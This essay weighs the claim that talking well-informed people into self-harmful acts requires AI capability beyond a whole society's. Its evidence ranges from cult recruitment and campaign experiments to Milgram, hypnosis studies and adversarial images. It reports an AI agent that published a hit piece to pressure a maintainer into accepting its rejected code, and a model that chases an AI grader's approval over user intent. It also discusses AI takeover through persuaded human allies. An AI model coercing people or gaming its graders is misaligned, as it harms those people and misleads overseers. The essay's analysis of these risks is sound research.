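# Does persuading people to harm themselves require disproportionately high AI capability?

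## What the claim says

An AI system without a body or legal standing needs people to do most things in the physical world, such as signing a lease, mixing reagents in a laboratory or carrying a package. It is much less limited if it can talk people into acting for it, which is why persuasion appears in so many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Some writers on AI risk expect that a sufficiently capable system could talk people into almost anything, including acts that would ruin them.

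Sceptics argue that persuading a well-informed person to act against their own interests is far harder than most tasks. They think an AI could match a whole society at solving problems and still fail to manipulate one person. No single author has set out this claim in full. It comes from remarks and arguments by several people, who often mean different things by persuasion.

How much a disembodied system needs other people is debatable. In a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, George Mason University economist Bryan Caplan argued that dangerous projects need many inputs at once, and that more of one input rarely makes up for a lack of another. Perfect plans for a nuclear bomb are useless to someone who has only the materials in their home town. Caplan was talking about people who use AI as an adviser, but his point also applies to a system with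 its own aims, because plans are one input and people control most of the others.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion means changing what a person believes or does through communication rather than force or payment. A chatbot that changes a hesitant patient's mind about a vaccine by showing them the trial results has persuaded them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. The chatbot would be manipulating the patient if it instead kept bringing up their mother's death until they agreed out of fear.

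*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It also separates harmful processes from harmful outcomes, and the sceptics' claim is about outcomes. In the paper's terms, manipulation is always a harmful process because it subverts the person's ability to decide. It leads to a harmful outcome only if the attempt works and the resulting change runs against the person's interests. Frightening a smoker into quitting, for example, is a harmful process with a good outcome.

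Trade differs from both because the person gets something in return. In February 2026, Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* described RentAHuman, a startup that connects AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) with people willing to do physical jobs for them. The site had more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more, without needing to persuade them.

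Coercion restricts a person's options by force or threat. In February 2026, a maintainer of a widely used Python library rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him to try to shame him into accepting the change, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent used only words, but the pressure came from the damage to his reputation.

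Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. Suppose an agent emails an accounts clerk in the finance director's name and asks for an urgent payment. The clerk may reason well and still send the money, because they falsely believe the request came from the director.

Real cases mix these categories. A car dealer offers a test drive, an employer offers a promotion, and a friend offers their company, so much of what people call persuasiveness is the ability to give others what they want. An AI system that has only words lacks most of these means, while one with a bank account has some of them. The ability of AI agents to hire people is therefore weak evidence of their persuasiveness, although it may matter a great deal for how dangerous they are.

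An act is self-harmful if the person, fully informed and reflecting calmly, would judge it to be against their own interests. Suicide is the extreme case, but giving one's savings to a stranger also counts, as does ruining one's career by leaking an employer's secrets. A well-informed person knows the relevant facts, that they are dealing with an AI, and that its aims may conflict with theirs.

Under these definitions, honest argument alone cannot lead a well-informed person to a self-harmful act, since an act that still looked right after calm reflection would not count as self-harmful. The definitions also exclude the email to the clerk, because the clerk does not know who is writing. The persuader has to disturb the person's judgement for long enough to get the act done, while the person knows that something may be trying to do this. These restrictions make the claim easier to defend than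 it first sounds, but they also leave out much of the fraud and impersonation that people worry about.

### Levels of persuasive ability

Super-persuasion means persuasion well beyond that of the best human persuaders, but people use the word for anything from very good salesmanship to mind control. A five-level scale from the online debate about AI risk roughly matches the four levels that OpenAI once used for its own models in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy for tracking catastrophic risks. The two scales are paired below.

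| Level | What the system can do | Nearest level in OpenAI's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Convince people in settings that suit it, such as explaining a well-supported idea, but less well than a friend or a decent salesperson | Low: as effective as a low-quality article |
| Ordinary human | Match a friend who badly wants something, or the best salesperson at a local dealership | Medium: as effective as a typical opinion piece or one-to-one conversation |
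| Charismatic leader | Give people goals they would never otherwise have had, as the most persuasive figures in history did | High: as effective as someone who changes the course of a country |
| Hypnotic | Achieve much stronger effects than any human persuader, though still within limits | Critical: able to move almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Arbitrary control | Produce any action that the person's body can perform | None |

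Super-persuasion in the strict sense begins at the hypnotic level, which a system could reach in two ways. It might be no more persuasive than a great demagogue in any one conversation, but hold millions of conversations at once and tailor each one to the listener. Or it might get a single person to act completely out of character, by means that onlookers could not understand.

Arbitrary control is the least plausible level. A system would have to work out which brain state produces a given movement and then cause that state using only text or sound. The best argument that this is possible is that researchers can make an AI model give an output of their choosing by making small, innocent-looking changes to its input. But the most reliable way to find such changes uses the model's internal parameters. Nobody has the equivalent for a human brain, and conversation reveals little of what goes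 on inside a person.

Caplan's best-known remark on the subject is about this end of the scale. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had granted that even a superintelligent machine could manage only so much manipulation. Caplan replied that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself", adding that "Words don't work that way." Wiblin agreed. Caplan is very probably right about ten words, but his example tightly restricts how much the machine can say, however intelligent it is. A chess engine that starts without its queen and rooks can lose to a much weaker player. The remark leaves open what a system that the person consults every day could do with ten thousand words spread over months.

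### The persuasion threshold

A small amount of notation makes the claim precise. Let P(c, a, t) be the chance that a system of capability c, when it tries, gets person t to do act a. Capability here means how well the system performs across cognitive tasks in general. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, is only a stand-in for it. Now choose a probability p, for example one half. The persuasion threshold is the lowest capability at which the chance of success reaches p:

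θ(a, t) = the smallest c for which P(c, a, t) ≥ p

If no capability is enough, the threshold is infinite. Write S for the capability of a society-level system, meaning an AI that matches the combined problem-solving ability of a human society. The claim is then an inequality:

θ(a, t) > S, where a is a self-harmful act and t is a well-informed person

Most other tasks require capability no higher than S, because a society-level system can by definition work out anything a society can, from designing an aircraft to running a vaccine trial. Persuasion is disproportionately hard, according to the claim, because it requires capability above S.

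The inequality has a definite meaning only once p and the conditions of the attempt are fixed. For the same person and the same act, the threshold could be low for a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and enormous for near-certain success. The threshold depends just as much on the time available, the channel and what the persuader knows about the person, so it differs between ten words from a stranger and a year of daily conversation. If the inequality is supposed to hold for every well-informed person, a single counterexample refutes it. A more defensible version covers most well-informed people and acts that would seriously harm them.

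AI companies have also written informal thresholds. The Critical level in OpenAI's 2023 policy specifies the person ("almost anyone") and the act (one against "their natural interest"), but not the probability or what the person knows. OpenAI dropped this threshold in April 2025, when it moved persuasion out of the policy in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, to be handled through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google labels exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that would reasonably add to harm on a severe scale. This bar is lower than the sceptics', since the people affected need not be well informed or act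 against their own interests.

The sceptics claim that the AI capability required to persuade someone to act rises faster than linearly as the act becomes more harmful to that person. If the requirement grew with the square of the harm, for example, an act ten times as harmful would take a hundred times the capability. The word "super-linear" can also describe the opposite situation, in which persuasive effect rises faster than linearly with capability. Each improvement in AI would then bring a larger gain in influence than the one before, and the sceptics would have reason to worry.

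Even in this second sense, the word depends on the choice of units. Suppose each further step in harm requires ten times as much training compute. The requirement curves upward on a graph of compute but is a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of compute. Capability has no natural unit, so neither graph is more correct than the other. The inequality avoids this problem because stretching or squeezing the scale never changes which of two capabilities is greater, so a threshold above S remains above it.

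### Three curves that would make the requirement disproportionate

For a given person and act, the chance of successful persuasion can be plotted against AI capability. At least three shapes of that curve would put the threshold very high, and they lead to different expectations about the future.

The curve could stay flat for a long way and then rise steeply. This would happen if manipulation needed many skills at once, such as reading the person, keeping their trust and choosing the moment, and failed whenever one of them failed. If it needed ten such skills and each independently worked 50% of the time, about 0.1% of attempts would succeed. If each worked 90% of the time, about 35% of attempts would succeed, and at 99%, about 90% would. Super-persuasion would then arrive late and suddenly, and tests on weaker systems would give little warning.

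Steadily diminishing returns are another possibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in capability adds two percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 10% to 50% would then take twenty tenfold increases. Progress would be slow, and people would have warning of it. But diminishing returns alone would not make persuasion unusual. In the same interview, Wiblin observed that research also gives roughly logarithmic returns when more people work on a problem. The sceptic has to show, with measurements, that returns to persuasion diminish faster than returns elsewhere. A later section covers the measured curves.

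The curve could also level off below p, in which case the threshold is infinite and the prediction is "never". Some domains do have a skill ceiling, a level beyond which more ability no longer improves results. In noughts and crosses, for example, two competent players always draw, however intelligent they are. Persuasion might have a ceiling because people are unpredictable and hard to read, because they push back when they notice pressure, or because a conversation carries too little information in either direction. But "never" would only mean that the success rate never reaches p. If p were one half and success levelled off at 30%, three in ten attempts would still work.

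All three curves look much the same for weak systems, with a low chance of success that rises slowly or hardly at all. A finding that today's models rarely persuade people to act against their own interests is therefore consistent with all three, and with a threshold only slightly above current capability.

### The opposite prediction

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on X on 24 October 2023 (US time) that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post in full. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) describes him as expecting superhuman persuasion long before general intelligence, which would place it earlier than he did, since he was comparing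 it with superhuman general intelligence.

He gave no argument in the post and did not say what the superhuman persuader would persuade people to do. His prediction and the sceptics' claim could therefore both be true. An AI might be better than every human campaigner at changing votes and still be unable to get a well-informed person to give away their house. The two views conflict only if superhuman persuasion includes persuading well-informed people to harm themselves.

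Others dispute the order itself. A commenter on the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects superhuman mathematics long before superhuman persuasion, reasoning that evolution selected humans for persuading one another and hardly at all for mathematics, so the human standard in persuasion is much harder to beat. The commenter was unsure, though, because language models already write good legal arguments and persuasive forum posts. The essay itself objects on different grounds. It argues that if ambitious humans have taken over countries, an AI only slightly more persuasive than they were could do so through human allies, without hypnotic powers. Even if the inequality holds, this argument makes it much less reassuring.

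Altman's worry has since changed. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, he recalled a warning someone once gave him about people who think they are immune to propaganda: "They just haven't found the right thing for you yet." On that view, everyone has a finite threshold. But he said he thinks a lot about a model that the whole world talks to and that "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone, including the model, intending it. A threshold for one person and one act does not describe this case well, because each person's shift could be tiny and the danger would come from everyone shifting the same way. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried and said that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

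## The argument from society's intelligence to a single person

The main argument for the inequality starts from everyday life. Most adults deal constantly with people who want something from them, and some of those people are clever and well funded. Yet nobody seems able to talk a well-informed adult into ruin on demand. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A society contains enormous combined intelligence.
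2. Some parts of it have strong motives to control particular individuals.
3. Even so, nobody in it can reliably talk an arbitrary well-informed person into a self-harmful act.
4. A society-level system would have no decisive advantage over the society it matches.
5. So a society-level system would fail too.

Many people and organizations have a motive to persuade others to harm themselves. Intelligence services want foreign officials to hand over secrets, and fraudsters want pensioners' savings. Prisons are some evidence that people using only words usually fail. Prisoners have a strong motive to escape, years to try and daily contact with guards, but they rarely talk their way out. The guards know what the prisoners want and would lose their jobs for opening the gate. Cults and political movements fit the argument less well, as the next section describes.

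Fraudsters sometimes succeed, so the argument works only if "reliably" means with a fairly high probability, such as one half.

### What society has tried and what it could do

The human record covers only the efforts people have actually made. Let E be the greatest capability that anyone has ever used to try to talk one informed person into a self-harmful act. If all such attempts have failed, then θ(a, t) > E. The claim requires θ(a, t) > S, and E is far smaller than S, because no country has ever put all its scientists, writers and psychologists to work on persuading one person to empty her bank account. A country of 300 million people that assigned thirty of them to one target would be using a ten-millionth of its population.

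People in society also work against each other. Advertisers compete for the accountant's money, and many others try to protect her. Her bank queries an unusual transfer, the police pursue fraudsters, and her sister tells her that the investment sounds wrong. When a fraudster fails, one small part of society has lost to another. That failure is weak evidence about whether an attacker with the ability of the whole society would fail against only the few people looking after her.

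An AI system could give the accountant its undivided attention for months, remember everything she told it, and try to persuade her many times. Repeated attempts on the same person would help less than independent ones, though. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, 693 attempts would give even odds of at least one success. But if she refuses one request because she has no wish to be poor, she will probably refuse the next for the same reason, and after a few strange requests she may stop replying or call her sister.

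Sceptics can also doubt that extra effort would make persuasion much more effective. The accountant is awake for about sixteen hours a day and can follow one conversation at a time, so thirty million persuaders could do little except prepare better lines for the one who speaks. Governments with enormous budgets pay, threaten and imprison people instead of relying on argument, which suggests that they expect little from more of it. The argument from society's intelligence therefore depends on how much capability between E and S would add to persuasion. Sceptics have offered several reasons to think that it would add very little.

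### Whether persuasion has a low skill ceiling

In chess and mathematics, a few people far outperform everyone else. Both fields have clear rules, an objective test of success and little noise. Persuasion has none of these, so sceptics infer that its skill ceiling is low. In sales, they argue, finding the right customers and making many attempts matter more than talent once a salesperson is reasonably competent. Famous politicians mostly rose to power only once or twice, so it is hard to tell whether they were gifted at persuasion or had good timing.

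Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reasoned similarly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove because the outcome is partly random, and that humans are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two such tasks, forecasting events such as elections and "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

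Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction differs from the sceptics' claim because it compares AI with trained humans rather than with a whole society. An AI could beat every trained human at this kind of persuasion, which would prove them wrong, and still fail to persuade most well-informed people.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects much faster progress, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. Someone who had met only the people of one village could not have predicted how charismatic the most charismatic person in the world is. Similarly, an observer in 1980 might have thought that forecasting had peaked with professional pundits. Researchers have since identified individuals who forecast much better, and then found ways to combine forecasts that beat those individuals.

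Protein structure is another case where a human plateau was misleading. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), people had stalled at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein shapes when DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The essay also cites Forecasting Research Institute results on forecasting, the other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Language models had passed the median member of the public and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters, a gap that would close by mid-2027 if the trend continued. Parity would not refute the prediction, because models would also reach parity if they could not exceed the human level.

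Proteins are also an easier subject than people because they do not resist and because AlphaFold had a large collection of known structures to learn from. There are few records of informed people being talked into ruining themselves, and experiments to collect more would be unethical. However, AI Futures Project points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently an AI would have to learn to get something useful from them.

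Critics of the low ceiling also argue that persuading a crowd differs from persuading one person. The writer of a speech to a million people can use only what they have in common, while a persuader in a private conversation can draw on everything the other person has written online. The best human persuaders rarely have that much information about a stranger or the time to study it, so their record may be weak evidence of where the ceiling lies for a persuader that has both.

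Another reply is that people's preferences are not fully consistent. Suppose someone prefers flat C to flat A, flat B to flat C, and flat A to flat B. If they own A, they will pay £1 to swap it for C, another £1 to swap C for B, and another £1 to swap B for A. They then own A again and are £3 poorer, although each swap looked like an improvement. A persuader that could find such loops in a person's preferences could lead them into a loss through steps that each seem attractive.

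Real people would probably notice after a round or two, and a well-informed person would be watching for it. Inconsistencies also tend to appear between options that are close in value, and few people are undecided about whether to keep their home. The reply is more convincing when someone is torn, for example between loyalty to an employer and a duty to expose wrongdoing. A persuader would then only need to strengthen one side of an existing conflict.

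### The arms race between deceiving and resisting deception

Sceptics can also argue that humans should have evolved solid resistance to deceivers of roughly human ability. Once humans had language, each person gained from deceiving others and from seeing through their deceptions. Better hunting brings diminishing rewards once a group is much cleverer than its prey, but an advantage over one's neighbours stays valuable because the neighbours keep improving too. If a trick exists that would work on nearly everyone, finding it probably takes more than human intelligence, since otherwise someone would have used it already and people would have adapted.

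This argument supports a threshold above the level of a single clever human, but it does not show that the threshold lies above S, which is much higher. It is also uncertain how long humans have had language complex enough for the race to matter.

Resistance to human deceivers may not carry over to AI, because the clues people rely on come from dealing with humans. A stranger who writes a thoughtful 600-word answer to a question has spent time on it, and readers reasonably take that as a sign of goodwill. A language model can write an answer like that for everyone who asks. Readers who know the writer is an AI should no longer infer goodwill from the answer, but they may still feel cared for.

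Natural selection also did not favour people who were impossible to deceive. Someone who trusted nobody would avoid every fraud but could not trade, marry or take a doctor's advice, so cooperation requires some openness to deception. The immune system evolved in a similar race between attack and defence, and new viruses still get past it. The arms race makes it unlikely that an easy trick would work on everyone, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a patient persuader could succeed by earning a person's trust honestly for a year and then abusing it.

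### How much a conversation can carry

A third argument is that intelligence cannot make up for limited access to a person. A system that can only write to someone is like the chess engine without its queen and rooks, because it learns little about the person and can do little to them.

The channel is narrow. A person who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 15,000 words in an hour, or about 5.5 million in a year of daily hour-long conversations. The brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, and the person's typed replies reveal almost nothing about any of them. Similarly, someone who sees only a computer's screen cannot tell which attack will work on it, because computers with different operating systems can show identical screens but be vulnerable to different attacks.

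Chaos theory makes the point more precisely. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀ and it grows at rate λ, then after time t it is

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

A prediction becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because the length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, better measurement extends it only slightly. If errors grew tenfold every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only three days. This is why weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. It is not known whether the brain as a whole does, but if it does, even a superintelligence could not predict far in advance what someone would do after a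 given speech.

However, a persuader does not need to predict that far. It can say something, read the answer and adjust, much as a good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers without calculating its whole path. People persuade each other every day without knowing anything about neurons. The limits on prediction rule out a script written in advance that would make a stranger do something terrible next month, but they still leave room for steering someone through small corrections.

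The person can make corrections too. They can sleep on the decision, talk to a friend or reread the conversation in a calmer mood, and each of these undoes some of the persuader's work while the persuader is out of contact. Correcting one's own decisions takes much less intelligence than talking someone else into bad ones. This point supports the sceptics most for acts that take time and several separate decisions, such as selling a house, and least for acts that take a few seconds.

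The chess comparison is imperfect. A handicap raises the ability required to win by an amount that depends on the opponent, and an engine without its queen still beats a beginner. A player who starts a chess game without some pieces does not get them back, but an AI system that makes itself useful may gain access to a person's email, calendar and bank account. People also do not usually treat a helpful assistant as an opponent.

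### Influence that does not pass through judgement

The persuasion discussed so far works only if the listener understands the persuader's words and weighs them. Researchers studying vision have looked for a kind of influence that skips this step. Slight changes to a picture's pixel values can mislead an AI model, and researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. An image-recognition network may confidently label an altered picture of an elephant as a clock, while a person still sees an elephant, perhaps with faint speckling.

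*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that people also made more mistakes on such pictures when they saw them only briefly. A control that turned the same pattern of changes upside down suggested that the mistakes were due to the specific changes and not just the added noise. Two years later, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* cast doubt on earlier reports that people and networks see such images alike. It found only weak agreement, which fell to near chance after controlling for which images people saw and which answers they could choose from.

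Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, designed their experiments to deal with several such problems. In one, about 390 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. The researchers had altered one version so that networks would classify it as, for example, a cat, and the other so that networks would classify it as a truck. The photograph showed neither. When asked which version looked more like a cat, people tended to pick the one altered towards cats, and when asked about trucks, they tended to pick the other. A preference for the sharper or less distorted picture cannot explain that shift.

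The effect on people was small. With the smallest alteration, which changed brightness by at most 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the expected picture on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network that had played no part in designing the alterations chose it on 85.3%. The alterations slightly shifted people's choices between two poor answers, but people still made few errors when the researchers asked them what a single altered picture showed.

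Sohl-Dickstein, one of the co-authors, still finds the result worrying. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), he said that targeted manipulation of people was one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. If a system generated video, sound and text in real time for his particular brain, based on his online history, he said, "I wouldn't stand a chance." The experiment supports only part of this fear, because it used the same still pictures for everyone and moved their choices by a few percentage points.

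*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported a stronger result, using networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to design changes to animal pictures. Fooling such a network takes changes that look more meaningful to people. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. With the largest changes in the main range, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer, people gave it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

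These changes were larger than the barely visible ones in the other study, but still much smaller than the usual difference between two photographs. In some pictures, the network added features of the target animal that people could recognise. To that extent, people were correctly reporting what the altered picture showed.

The two 2023 studies weaken one part of the argument from the narrow channel. The researchers designed the images using a computer model that resembles human vision closely enough that the images worked on people whose brains had never been measured. An attacker may therefore not need to read a particular person's mind if there is a good model of how human minds work in general.

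Controlling behaviour is still a long way off. The participants were labelling animals, with nothing at stake and no reason to resist. People deciding whether to harm themselves draw on their memories and values as well as what they see, and they often have time to reconsider. Nobody has a model of human decisions that can be used to shape conversation the way these networks were used to alter pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues say it is an open question whether such alterations could even make a face look more trustworthy, which would be a much smaller step. They add that a weak effect on each person could still matter across a population.

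### What it means to match a society

The argument treats S as a single number, which assumes that a system reaches society's level on every task at once. Real systems develop unevenly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and helped solve long-standing open problems. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. On a test of work with spreadsheets and reports, such as calculating what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport, it answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, as International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports.

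Five correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that was right 91% of the time would get about that score if every question were equally hard and each attempt independent. But a firm using the model would still have to check its figures, and few people would expect to need to do that with a system that solves open problems in mathematics.

The unevenness extends to dealing with people. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. A persuader needs to understand what someone wants more than to solve hard problems, yet common standards for general intelligence may not measure that ability at all. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" an artificial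 general intelligence. Its definition is based on intellectual tasks done at a computer and explicitly excludes interacting with other people.

"Society-level" can therefore mean at least two things. If it means exactly equal to society at every task, the argument holds because the system has no advantage at persuasion by definition, but nobody is likely to build such a system. If it means equal to society overall, with strengths in some areas making up for weaknesses in others, the system could be far better or far worse than society at persuasion, and the human record cannot establish which.

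The direction of the gap probably depends on what developers reward in training. Zvi also found Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user intended something else. Winning a judge's approval is evidently a separate skill from understanding what a person needs, and a manipulator could accomplish a lot with the first.

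## What the most persuasive humans have achieved

The human record mostly supports the premise that nobody can reliably talk a well-informed person into harming themselves. People have led others to abandon careers, give away their savings and even kill themselves, and few of these persuaders were unusually intelligent. But they usually failed with most of the people they tried to persuade, and they rarely relied on words alone. They had authority over their followers, cut them off from friends, lied to them or persisted for years. Many of the people they persuaded had also come to them looking for something.

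### Recruitment to the Unification Church

In the 1970s many parents in Europe and America believed that new religious movements had found an irresistible way to control minds. The best known of these movements was Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, whose young Western converts gave up university to spend long days raising money on the street. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested the parents' belief by following everyone who attended the church's residential weekend workshops, not only those who joined. If the techniques were irresistible, everyone who attended should have become a member.

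The workshop conditions favoured the church. According to Barker's *In God's Name*, the workshops cut guests off from the outside world and gave them little chance to talk to each other without a member present. Guests were likely to have company even when they went to the bathroom. Yet 90% of the more than 1,000 guests did not join, and most of those who did later left of their own accord. *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, Sexton's (1984) review of Barker's book about the research, reports that about 4% of guests were full-time members two years later. Another study, *Psychological induction into the large-group*, followed guests through a 21-day series of workshops. It found that 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined.

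Critics of cults think 4% is a lot for one weekend. They estimate that about 1% of people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward, and those people went home to their families and jobs afterwards. But the church's weekend guests were far from a random sample, since they had already accepted an invitation. Barker found that converts were disproportionately middle-class idealists, often already seeking a religious answer to the world's problems. In the 21-day study, those who joined had weaker ties outside the church than those who dropped out late. This suggests that the church was largely finding suitable people. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, estimates that it probably never had more than a few thousand Western members in the late 1970s and 1980s. The church exaggerated the number to look successful, and its opponents exaggerated it to make the church look dangerous.

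Joining was also milder than the acts the sceptics have in mind. Many converts were glad at the time that they had joined, and they could leave. If near-total control of a person's surroundings for a weekend gets one guest in ten to join, it would presumably get far fewer to do something plainly ruinous.

### Political campaigns

Voters know what a campaign wants from them, so they resemble the well-informed person in the claim more than a church's weekend guests do. Campaigns also have money, professional staff and a strong motive to find out what works.

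Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising in American elections with nine new ones. In general elections, contact during the last two months raised a candidate's share of the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts. The nine new experiments, which tested face-to-face conversations, found an average effect of zero. Rival campaigns could not have cancelled out an effect by targeting the same voters, because they did not know which voters were in the experimental group.

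Campaigns had larger effects when voters had fewer cues about how to vote. In ballot measures, which carry no party labels, contact shifted the vote by about 3.2 points. Contact long before a general election seemed to shift it by about 2 points when researchers measured straight away, but the effect had disappeared when they measured later. Targeting persuadable voters also helped. Kalla and Broockman's summary for campaigners describes a group that ran early experiments to identify them. In one state, targeting those voters won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the usual targeting methods.

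People are therefore easiest to persuade when they have no firm commitment and have not yet heard the other side. Most people are more committed to keeping their home than to a party, so these results favour the sceptics. They are weaker evidence about the best persuaders, because canvassers are ordinary people with a few minutes on a doorstep. In two of the experiments the candidates knocked on doors themselves, and the estimated effects were much larger, at 21 and 42 points, but the confidence intervals were wide, from about 0 to 41 and from 5 to 80. If the effect is real, some of it probably comes from the surprise of meeting the candidate rather than from what the candidate says.

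### Hypnosis, electric shocks and trust in the experimenter

Hypnosis is popularly thought to overpower the will. In a 1939 experiment, three of four hypnotised people reached for a live rattlesnake, which was behind glass they could not see, and two others threw acid at an assistant. The researcher also asked 42 people who were not hypnotised to pick up the snake, and 41 refused to go near it. In a 1952 repetition, seven of eight hypnotised people complied.

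Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, suspected that the comparison was unfair because nobody had pressed the unhypnotised people as hard. They repeated the experiment at the University of Sydney with a venomous red-bellied black snake, again behind hidden glass. Students also had to take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with a bare hand, then throw what looked like the same acid in an assistant's face. The most important control group consisted of six students who had not responded to hypnosis and were told to pretend that they had. The hypnotist did not know who was pretending.

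| Group of students | Tried both acid tasks |
|---|---|
| Hypnotised | 5 of 6 |
| Pretending to be hypnotised | 6 of 6 |
| Awake, with an experimenter who acted as if they would comply | 5 of 6 |
| Awake, with an experimenter who acted as if they would refuse | 1 of 6 |

Hypnosis added nothing to the power an experimenter already had. Nearly all the students who complied said afterwards that they had felt safe because responsible scientists would not let them come to harm. They supposed that someone had removed the snake's venom or that the assistant would duck. They were right to expect precautions, so they were not harming themselves. When Orne and Evans informally asked fellow academics to do the same things, all of them refused even to take out the coin, whatever the pressure. The academics were not experimental subjects and had no reason to assume that anyone had arranged for their safety.

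Orne and Evans say they did not settle whether hypnosis can compel real harm. They doubt that any laboratory could, because participants will do almost anything an experimenter seems to expect. In earlier trials, participants continued for longer than the experimenters could tolerate at a task that involved adding up rows of random numbers, tearing each finished page into at least 32 pieces and starting on the next.

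Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments relied on the same trust, but the apparent victim was someone else. In the first version, published in 1963, an experimenter at Yale told participants to give a man a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer. The shocks were fake. Of the 40 participants, 26 went to the maximum of 450 volts. Jerry Burger's 2009 replication stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70% of participants were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version. In a 2017 Polish replication, 72 of 80 people went to the highest of ten levels.

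These success rates are well over half, and the experimenter got them with a few dull sentences, such as "The experiment requires that you continue." The setting mattered much more than the wording. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave the same orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, 4 of 40 participants obeyed to the end. Burger and his colleagues later reported that nobody continued after the last prompt, which told people they had no other choice. Only a little over half of Milgram's participants said afterwards that they had fully believed the shocks were painful, so some of the others were probably relying on the experimenter, as the Sydney students did.

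An AI system that can only write is more like the experimenter on the telephone than the one in the room. It could still gain some of the experimenter's authority if people came to rely on its advice.

### Destructive cults

More than 900 people died, most of them from cyanide, in November 1978 at Jonestown, the preacher Jim Jones's settlement in the jungle of Guyana. Jones relied on more than persuasion, though people often cite the deaths as proof that a speaker can talk a crowd into suicide. About 300 of the dead were children, who had no real choice, and armed guards stood around the adults. Jones had isolated his followers from anyone who might contradict him and had told them that soldiers were coming to torture them.

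Heaven's Gate is a harder case for the sceptics, because there were no guards. In March 1997, 39 members, including the group's leader, killed themselves in a rented house in California because they expected a spacecraft travelling behind a comet to collect them. The case falls outside the claim, since no well-informed person would have expected that, but the members had plenty of access to people who would have told them it was false. The leaders had time and a very unusual set of followers. The group had perhaps 200 members in the mid-1970s, but most drifted away over the next twenty years, and those who died were largely the ones whom nothing had put off.

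Barker's article describes a similar process in one person, a well-educated woman in her early twenties whom Barker calls "Amy". Amy went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking that could have killed her. She had first answered an advertisement for yoga classes. The group that ran them also offered meditation and relief work in poor countries, which suited what she already believed, and she eventually moved in with the group.

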